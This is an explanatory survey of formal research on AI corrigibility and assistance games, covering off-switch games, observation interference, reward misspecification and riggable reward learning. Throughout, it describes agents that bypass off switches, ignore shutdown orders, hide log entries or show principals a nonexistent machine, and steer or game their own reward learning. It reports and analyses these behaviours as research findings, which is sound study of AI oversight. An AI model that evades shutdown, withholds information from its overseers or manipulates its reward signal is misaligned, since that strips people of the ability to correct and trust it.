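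Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should accept every shutdown request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right behaviour depends on the circumstances, so it applies the usual requirements, that an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests, only in specified circumstances. It also drops the usual rule that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, since it may be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Limiting the requirements would allow for cases like the toddler in the car, but someone would have to specify the circumstances correctly.

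Another approach is to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, without building either into a formal objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, calls corrigibility the strongest available reply to its own argument. It credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that such training could make deference stable. An agent trained this way might keep deferring after it had nothing left to learn from the principal, provided the behaviour carried over to situations unlike those in training.

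## When principal and agent see different things

In the original off-switch game, the agent knows nothing that the principal doesn't, so letting a rational principal decide can only help. Real agents often have information of their own. A coding agent may have read thousands of files that its user has never opened, while the user knows things about their computer and plans that they haven't mentioned. Neither is then clearly the better judge of whether an action should go ahead.

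### The partially observable off-switch game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues let each player see only a private observation that depends on a state S. The state is drawn from a prior that both players know, and it determines what the agent's action is worth. As before, the agent can bypass the off switch and act, wait for the principal's decision, or switch itself off. Both players earn u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. The state includes the principal's preferences, which the principal observes, so the game in which the agent is uncertain only about the goal is a special case.

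The main example is the File Deletion game. The principal wants to delete some files, and the agent has code for the job. The principal's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the principal knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

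| Principal's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails to delete anything on the newer one.

Suppose the agent always waits. The principal can't see the code, so they must give the same answer for both types. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. The expected reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

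These answers are wrong for legacy code on both systems, since the principal refuses it where it works and allows it where it fails. The agent can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits for the principal's answer only when the code is modern. The expected reward is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

| Arrangement | Expected reward |
|---|---|
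| The agent decides alone | 0.5 |
| The agent always waits | 1 |
| The agent runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| Both players know the version and the code | 2 |

The best agent therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the principal is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and both want the same thing.

Bypassing the off switch benefits the principal here, at least as measured by the game's shared payoff. Garber and colleagues still consider the result a concern, because that payoff may not capture everything a person cares about. One purpose of an off switch is to guard against errors in the agent's objective, and an agent that bypasses the switch to increase a flawed payoff removes that protection.

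### Who should decide

The answer is simple when one player's observations are redundant, meaning they add no information about the state beyond what the other player has observed. For example, the principal might read a thermometer while the agent has only a blurred photograph of it. The principal may not know what the photograph shows, but seeing it couldn't improve their estimate of the temperature.

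Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits, and if the principal's observations are redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits. The better-informed player can safely make every decision because the other's observations add no information. This holds even if neither player knows the whole state, so it generalises the result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose principal knows exactly what the action is worth.

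It also means that an agent that knows everything its principal knows, including the principal's preferences, has no reason to defer. In the File Deletion game, each player has information the other lacks, and under the best pair of policies each makes some of the decisions.

### How better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues use a variant of the File Deletion game to show that an agent can defer less often as its principal becomes better informed. This variant has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

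| Principal's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the principal can see only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so the principal refuses. If it is 2, the principal agrees. The agent can't improve on this by acting alone, so it always waits, and the expected reward is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

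If the principal can see the full version number, their best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. This would raise the expected reward to 7/6 even if the agent still waited every time. But the new answers suit only type B. With type A, the principal would refuse on 1.0, where the code works, and agree on 1.1, where it fails. The agent therefore runs type A code without asking, which raises the expected reward to 8/6, or 4/3. As a result of the principal's better information, the agent waits in half of cases instead of all of them.

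Making the agent less informed can have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which helps a novice programmer but may do an expert more harm than good. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many, because then the attempt helps both novices and experts. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, even though this hurts an expert whose code has only some bugs. The less informed agent therefore waits a third of the time instead of two thirds.

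Garber and colleagues show, however, that the best policy pair's expected reward never falls when either player's observations become more informative. This extends the earlier result about free information from one decision-maker to two. The expected reward depends on the information available to each player, not the total. Suppose an action is worth 2 if two coins show different sides and −1 if they match. If each player sees one coin, the best pair earns 0.75 on average. If the principal learns only whether the coins match and the agent learns nothing, the best pair earns 1, although the players together know less.

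Deference can fall while reward rises because waiting also sends the principal a message. In the original File Deletion game, a principal who knows the agent's policy can infer that the code is modern when the agent waits and asks. When either player's information changes, a different message may become the most useful, and sending it may require the agent to wait less often.

### Limited messages

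Letting the agent send ordinary messages, so that it doesn't have to communicate by waiting, removes the problem if it has at least as many messages as there are possible observations. The agent can then report everything it has seen, so there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits. In the File Deletion game, two messages are enough to achieve the maximum reward of 2.

A smaller set of messages can make the agent defer less than it would with no messages. In Garber and colleagues' example, the agent observes one of two rare cases, each with probability p, or a common case with probability 1 − 2p. The principal makes one of four equally likely observations. The payoffs in the table are already multiplied by the probability of the agent's observation, so the expected reward is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

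| Principal's observation | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Second | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Third | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent always waits and the principal agrees only after the fourth observation, which earns an expected reward of 30/4 = 7.5. With two messages, the agent can tell the principal which rare case has occurred and act alone in the common case. This earns 39/4 = 9.75, but the agent waits only with probability 2p, or 2% of the time if p is 0.01. With three messages, the agent can always report what it saw and wait, which earns 41/4 = 10.25.

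The paper's proof omits a tie when there are two messages. The agent could always wait, using one message for rare case 1 and the other for both remaining cases, which also earns 9.75. Changing the two entries of −1 to −0.75 breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the conclusion still holds with slightly different numbers.

If the principal can report everything they have observed, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent never waits. But Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which taking away the principal's only means of sending a message makes the agent wait less.

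An agent that ranks deference above its task, as Nayebi proposes, always waits, regardless of what it and the principal know. Whether this lowers the expected reward depends on communication. In the File Deletion game, always waiting reduces the expected reward from 1.75 to 1 if the agent can't describe the code, but achieves the full 2 if the agent can describe it and the principal understands.

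### Principals who learn nothing from being asked

An optimal policy pair requires the principal to interpret the agent's decision to wait, and many people wouldn't do so. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate in advance reasoned only one or two steps about each other. They therefore also study a principal who ignores the agent's choice and allows the action whenever it looks good based on their own observations. A computer can efficiently find the agent's best response to such a principal, whereas finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard even in this one-round game.

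The expected link between information and deference still doesn't hold when the principal ignores the agent's choice, because the version-number and bug-fixing examples work the same way with this kind of principal. Ignoring the choice also creates a new problem, because better information for the principal can then reduce the expected reward.

| Principal's observation | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
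|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

In this game, a principal who sees the exact row allows the action only in row 1, because row 2 averages −0.5. The expected reward is 2/6, or 1/3. A principal who can tell only whether the row is 3 allows the action in rows 1 and 2, which together average 0.25. The agent then waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, so the expected reward is (1 + 2)/6, or 1/2. The better-informed principal refuses in row 2 because of a loss that the agent would have prevented. An agent that could choose what this principal sees would have a reason to show them less.

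*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how the same failure could cause an accident. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator can't see. Retrieving the item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they estimate the expected value of retrieval as 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

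Asking for approval has a penalty of 100. If the operator treats the question as routine, they will say yes, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It therefore goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably topples. Without further information, the operator would refuse only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator knows to stop it when it asks. The robot doesn't know how much this operator cares about safety, but asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 12% chance that they would object to the hazard. If that chance is 50%, the arrangement gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible, for example by keeping them rare.

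Repetition can also correct the failure. The hazardous retrieval topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, and a safe one does neither, so the operator will probably learn about the hazard from the first accident. The operator can learn sooner if the robot asks before every hazardous retrieval. Suppose the operator begins to take the question seriously only in the next round. Asking every time is then better than never asking if the chance that the operator would object is above 12% divided by the discount factor γ, or about 13% for γ = 0.9.

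The failure is more likely here than it would be in practice because the robot can only proceed or ask. The agent in an off-switch game can also abandon the action on its own.

### Observation interference

So far, each player's observations have been fixed, but in longer tasks the agent's actions can change what the principal sees. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an agent that fully shares its principal's goal would ever have a reason to give the principal less information.

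Under their definition, an action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the principal a strictly more informative observation. One observation is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first, by discarding details or adding noise, without knowing the true state. For example, an agent interferes by deleting a log file if the deletion's only effect is to give the principal less information.

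This definition treats each action in isolation, but the principal can also learn from which action the agent chooses. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the agent could follow another rule with the same effects and rewards from which the principal would learn more. The definition assumes that the principal knows which rule the agent is following. Suppose the agent knows that a door is locked. If it tried the handle while the principal watched, the principal would learn this too. A policy of leaving the door alone can therefore be interference, even though the agent has hidden nothing.

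Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a principal who knows the agent's policy can still assign correct probabilities to the possible states. Interference makes this principal more uncertain but doesn't mislead them, though it could mislead a principal who doesn't know the policy.

An agent without private information has no need to interfere with what the principal sees if the principal plays optimally. Suppose an agent tries to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics processors, on a machine that isn't keeping logs. The installation succeeds half the time. The principal then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the principal won't run it. If the agent turns logging on first, the principal runs the experiment only after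 a success, for an expected reward of 0.5. The best agent therefore reveals its failures. Training on feedback from people who see only part of an agent's work can instead reward it for hiding them.

### Interfering to pass on private information

In another example, the agent knows something it can't tell the principal. The principal asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. The agent knows which versions are compatible, but it can only hide entries from the list. The principal earns a reward of 1 for installing a version that is both available and compatible.

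The agent's best policy is to hide every incompatible version. If five versions are available and only one is compatible, a principal choosing at random has a 20% chance of success with the full list but always succeeds with the filtered one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal policy pair in this game includes interfering actions. The principal doesn't need to know about the filtering, because it will choose correctly even if it assumes the list is complete.

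Hiding incompatible versions to help the principal seems to conflict with the rule that free information can't hurt. Defining interference for whole policies resolves the conflict. A principal who knows that the agent hides incompatible versions learns from the filtered list which ones are compatible. The full list wouldn't show this, so the policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even though its individual actions do.

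Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the agent's policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If an equally effective policy gave the principal more information, the agent could switch to it, and the principal could ignore the extra information and act as before.

The agent also doesn't need interfering actions if it can send the principal unlimited messages, since it can report what it knows and leave the list unchanged. But the proof assumes that messages take no time to read and that the principal understands them. Neither assumption is fully realistic, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice, even for agents that can write to their users. For example, a user who wants one working version of CUDA may prefer a short list to a complete list with a compatibility report.

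### Interfering to learn what the principal wants

An agent may also interfere to make the principal's choices more informative. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the principal chooses one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU comes from Intel or AMD. The agent knows neither preference. Later, it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine on the principal's behalf.

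Suppose both machines on offer now are CPU machines. The principal will choose their preferred brand, for a reward of 1, and the agent will learn nothing about the more important preference, which is between CPU and GPU machines. If the principal is equally likely to prefer either type, the agent's later choice is worth 5 on average, since the right type is worth 10 and the wrong type 0. The expected total is 6. If the agent instead makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, the principal's choice will reveal which type they prefer. The principal then gets their preferred brand only half the time, but the agent's later choice is certain to be right, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

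This is interference under both definitions, and it is harder to defend than filtering a list because the agent shows the principal a machine that doesn't exist. The principal could make the interference unnecessary by using a code, such as choosing the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs". An optimal policy pair with such a code exists, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible, since people rarely give up what they want now to send a signal that nobody has agreed on. They prove that if both players can send unlimited messages, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent doesn't interfere and the principal doesn't need a code.

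The agent could instead ask the principal. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking would be tedious if the agent had many decisions to make. That is a reason to penalize each question for the time it takes the principal, as earlier models of asking questions do. It doesn't show that a false display is better than one well-chosen question, which would be enough in this example.

### Interfering to spare an error-prone principal

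The results so far assume that the principal chooses well given the information they have. Emmons and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational principal, who makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, can do better with less information.

Suppose the principal must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. At β = 1, the principal chooses it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%.

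| What the principal reads | Value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The manual's two cases average 3.86, slightly less than the summary's 3.93. The manual makes the principal a little more accurate when the stakes are high, where they already rarely made mistakes, and much less accurate when the stakes are low.

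Neither player has private information in this game, and the interference is again of both kinds. The agent's incentive depends on β. When β is below about 0.77, the manual is better, because the principal makes frequent mistakes even with the summary and benefits from knowing when the choice matters most. Emmons and colleagues prove that more information never hurts when β is close enough to zero. When β is large, withholding information helps if the information concerns only how much better the best option is, not which option is best.

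The explanation given for the example is that the manual is longer and easier to misread. That is plausible, but the manual's length plays no part in the calculation. The summary does better only because the model assumes that people become careless when they learn that a choice matters little. Whether an agent should shorten what it shows a real user therefore depends on how well this Boltzmann model describes that user's mistakes, and it predicted people's actions poorly in the Minecraft study.

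### The product-choice experiment

Emmons and colleagues measure how these incentives trade off by simulating a principal who chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The principal sees only one attribute of each product, and the agent sees the other attribute of some or all of them. The agent can hide up to four products, and the principal then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the rest. Hiding products that look bad to the agent prevents the principal from choosing them, but may also remove ones that look good to the principal.

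The researchers ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting. When the agent could see two of its attributes and the principal chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the agent did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the principal. As the principal became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what the principal knew. When the agent had no private information, each hidden product reduced the reward, and the best number of products to hide increased as the agent knew more.

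Exact values for the extreme cases are easy to calculate and follow the same pattern. An accurate principal here always chooses the visible product that scores highest on the attribute they can see.

| Products hidden | Agent knows nothing, accurate principal | Agent sees all its attributes, accurate principal | Agent sees all its attributes, random principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
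| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

With an accurate principal and a fully informed agent, hiding two or three products raises the average reward from 1.33 to 1.42. If the two could pool their information and choose the best product, they would average about 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little over half of that gain.

The principal in the experiment follows a fixed rule and infers nothing from the missing products. Emmons and colleagues didn't test people, who might notice the gaps and stop trusting the agent. They suggest that future systems could notify users when withholding something and let them override that choice.

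### Shared payoffs, single rounds and known rules

Both models assume that principal and agent have the same payoff and that nobody else is involved. With an opponent, even honest help can leave the principal worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender who expects to earn 3 against an attacker without an assistant. If the attacker knows that an assistant will tell the defender which of two states they are in, the attacker changes tactics. The assistant's best move is then still to reveal the state, because this raises the defender's payoff from 1 to 2, but that is less than the original 3. The assistant could avoid this loss by committing in advance to stay silent. Without a way to commit, it has a reason to speak once it has seen the state, and the attacker knows this.

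The partially observable off-switch game also lasts only one round and doesn't penalize the agent for taking up the principal's attention. Over many rounds, the principal could learn what the agent's questions mean, but the agent would also have future rounds to protect, which gave the agent in the 100-round game described earlier a reason to ignore shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many states and includes the original off-switch game as a special case. But its agent defers because of rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about the principal's goal. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like their examples arise in practice.

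Both models assume that the players know the rules of the game, including the prior and how each player's observations depend on the state. In an optimal policy pair, each player also acts as if they knew the other's policy. The algorithms from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let two players learn to coordinate through repeated play, but only when the principal alone has private information. If a user doesn't know that the agent runs legacy code without asking, they can't infer from a question that the code is modern. An agent with the wrong prior may also act without asking when it should have asked. In the File Deletion game, running legacy code without asking is worth 1 on average when the two versions are equally likely, but it loses reward on average if more than three quarters of users have version 2.0.

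## How the belief itself can go wrong

An agent that misjudges how many of its users have version 2.0 can correct the mistake as it meets more of them. Other errors can persist however much evidence the agent sees. This can happen when the true goal is missing from the agent's list of candidates, when the principal's behaviour fits several goals equally well, when the agent can influence the evidence, or when the principal has no fixed goal to discover.

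### When the true goal has no prior probability

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so an agent whose list of possible goals omits the true one becomes confident in whichever listed goal best explains the evidence, even if it explains it poorly.

Suppose an agent thinks its principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee, but the principal wants cocoa. Every morning, the principal takes out the milk first. The agent expects this 30% of the time from a coffee drinker and 20% from a tea drinker, so each morning multiplies the odds of coffee by 1.5. After 20 mornings, the agent is 99.97% sure that the principal wants coffee. Yet the chance that a coffee drinker would take out the milk first on all 20 mornings is about one in 29 billion. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, so the agent has no reason to suspect that all of them are wrong.

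Carey shows how this kind of error affects shutdown. In the basic game, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the principal knows which. The principal recommends one of two actions, and the agent then chooses. The safe action is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign in the agent's reward function into a plus, in which case the agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

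An agent with this error always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. It is uncertain about θ, but it does not consider the true value of −50. This happens with θ = 1 in 5% of games, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. Even with the best recommendations, the principal can expect only −1.05.

Carey then lets the principal order a shutdown, worth 0, before the risky action does any harm. The faulty agent ignores the order because it expects continuing to be worth at least 2. The table shows what happens when the designer tries to fix this.

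| Change to the agent | What the faulty agent does | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| It must obey shutdown orders | Shuts down on request | At least 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can take a route that avoids the off switch | Avoids the switch, in case the principal orders a shutdown by mistake | Negative |
| It must obey, and shutting down earns a large reward | Heads for shutdown, as does an agent without the error | 0 |
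| It must obey, and shutting down earns what it expected from continuing | Avoids the switch if this brings even a tiny benefit | Negative if it avoids the switch, at least 0.9 if not |

The mistake here is in the reward function, but Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problems. Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent test for missing features by checking whether it can explain its first few orders, but an error elsewhere in the model can defeat this test too. Carey imagines an agent that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but then always performs the bad action, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

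Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, and the failures in the table show that this is hard to arrange.

Another approach is to have the agent check whether any of its candidate goals fits the evidence. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup past a person. The person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's candidate goals concern only the cup's distance from the table. Because the push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, an ordinary learning algorithm infers that the person wants the cup lower.

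The researchers' method compares the push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. It then estimates the person's rationality coefficient as

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the easiest one, ‖u‖² measures effort, and k is the number of directions in which the person can push. In a simplified case with two directions, suppose someone pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 downwards. A downward push of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If the sideways force is only 0.1, β̂ is 100. A low value suggests that the person was trying to correct something the robot doesn't know about.

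Bobu and colleagues use recorded corrections from 12 people to convert β̂ into a probability that a correction is relevant to the robot's candidates. The robot learns less from a correction when this probability is low, and nothing when it is zero. In a user study, also with 12 participants, the method brought the robot's behavior significantly closer to what people wanted than ordinary learning did when they corrected something outside the robot's model, and it did no worse when they corrected something the robot knew about.

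The method prevents the robot from learning a wrong lesson, but, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes, the robot still doesn't learn the behaviour the person wants. The check can also miss an error. If the person had pushed the arm straight down for some unrelated reason, the push would have looked like an efficient request to move closer to the table.

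### When behaviour cannot identify the goal

Even if the true goal is on the list, the principal's behaviour may not distinguish it from the others. The inference ceiling in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* limits what a literal agent can learn from one action, but some ambiguities remain after unlimited observation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which ambiguities remain for several kinds of data.

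They prove that the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational principal, with a known β, identifies the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus for entering a state cancels the deduction for leaving it, so the total over a whole task changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

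The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a walk is equally likely to end in sunshine or rain. Someone who values sunshine at 10 and rain at −10 expects 0 from the walk, and so does someone with the opposite tastes. If the weather can affect them only when they walk, the two will behave identically.

A principal who never makes mistakes reveals less, because any reward function with the same best actions fits their behaviour. When mistakes follow the Boltzmann model, their frequency shows how much worse one action is than another. For the same reason, noisy comparisons between two outcomes can reveal more than perfectly reliable ones. Reliable comparisons might show that someone prefers cake to fruit and fruit to nothing, but not whether they would trade the fruit for a 50% chance of cake and a 50% chance of nothing.

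Ambiguity is harmless for planning if one policy is best under every reward function the agent still considers possible. That policy is then also best under their average, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing which is right. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study, though not reliable comparisons, are good enough for this as long as the agent acts in the environment where it learned the reward.

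The same ambiguity can be harmful in a new environment. If the agent's principal moves to a place where walks end in sunshine 90% of the time, the walk is worth 8 to a person who likes sunshine and −8 to one who likes rain. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fitted the old data perfectly can give an action any expected value. This result applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action and the state in which the agent takes it. Watching the principal in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

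Observing the principal in more environments is not enough to identify its reward function if the agent also doesn't know how rational the principal is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even an agent that can predict every action knows only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

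Suppose someone makes tea every morning and often lets it go cold. The natural explanation is that they want hot tea but are forgetful. Other explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

- they want to do everything they do, including letting the tea go cold, and they plan perfectly;
- they want the opposite of everything they do, and they always choose the worst action;
- they want nothing in particular, and they follow a fixed routine.

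For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Without an assumption about the planner, the agent therefore learns nothing about what the person wants, and any policy it follows could turn out badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show that every policy does badly under some possible reward function. Under that function, the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

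The proof compares a reward function with its reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, reversing them turns a total of G over t steps into t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under the original rewards. A policy that earns G falls short of the best by M − G under the original rewards and by G − m under the reversed ones. These two losses add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

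Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Since a short program can compute the behaviour from any explanation, no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three strange explanations add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the natural explanation also adds very little to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

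The natural explanation is probably more complex because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and product. This argument is not a proof, and the result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

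The agent therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they fail to get it, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One such assumption, the Boltzmann model, lets an agent learn from behaviour, but that behaviour cannot show that the assumption is right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

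### Biases and false beliefs

With suitable assumptions, an agent can infer the principal's biases along with the goal. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an agent that gives advice to a principal who makes the final decisions. If θ is the goal and φ describes the biases, the agent updates a joint belief after the principal responds to advice a′ with action a:

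b′(θ, φ) ∝ π(a | s, a′, θ, φ) b(θ, φ)

Suppose the agent recommends a restaurant and the principal refuses. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the principal dislikes the food. It thinks they would refuse 90% of the time if they disliked it and 10% of the time if they liked it, so the refusal raises the probability that they dislike it to 90%. But the principal might wrongly think the restaurant is an hour away. If there is a 50% chance of this, and it would make them refuse 90% of the time even if they liked the food, the probability that they dislike it rises only to 64%. The agent could learn more by recommending a similar restaurant next door to the principal.

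De Peuter and Kaski use a planner that can find such informative advice by simulating many possible futures, each with a goal and a set of biases drawn from the belief. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of products, an agent that inferred biases got better results for the principal than one that ignored them. The agent can't infer a bias that the model doesn't describe, so its success depends on the designer including the right kinds of bias.

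A principal can also be wrong about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb to a cupboard and take down the good tea leaves. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot simply pursues the stated goal, it will use the poor leaves within its reach.

Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the robot use the person's mistaken model to simulate the instructions. At the end of the simulated plan, the robot has made tea from good leaves, and the ladder is next to the cupboard. The true goal must be a subset of these facts, so the robot asks which of them matter and then looks for its own way to achieve them. Asking whether the person has forgotten anything wouldn't be enough, because people don't think to mention what they take for granted.

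*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea when the principal gives no plan. A tourist who doesn't know that a city has a metro asks for a route to a museum, expecting to walk through the centre and across the river. They don't ask to see these places because every route they know includes them. For each model of the city the tourist might have, the agent lists the places that every route to the museum must pass through. It then looks for a route that passes through all the listed places. It asks questions only if no such route exists, and chooses them to minimize the expected burden of asking.

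### When the agent can influence the evidence

An agent may also be able to affect what it learns about its goal, as when the agent in the earlier example pressures its principal into saying "coffee". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a better rule should have.

A learning process gives a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h. It is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function that it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If μ is one possible environment, this means that

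P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

An agent that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed θ with a correct likelihood model has an uninfluenceable learning process, because its actions can't change θ. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse isn't true.

In the main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, while being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say.

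| The child's belief about the parents | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to recommend either career, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, the child gets the same answer whichever one it asks. If their answers are independent, each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents happen to disagree, that choice still determines the career. If the child knows that only the mother will say "banker", it can choose the easier reward function by asking her.

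Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable learning process may accept a guaranteed loss to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father, even though asking the father scores higher under both reward functions.

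A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't expect to push its belief in a chosen direction. This rules out such certain losses but not all manipulation, so it isn't enough to make learning safe. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward for winning. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

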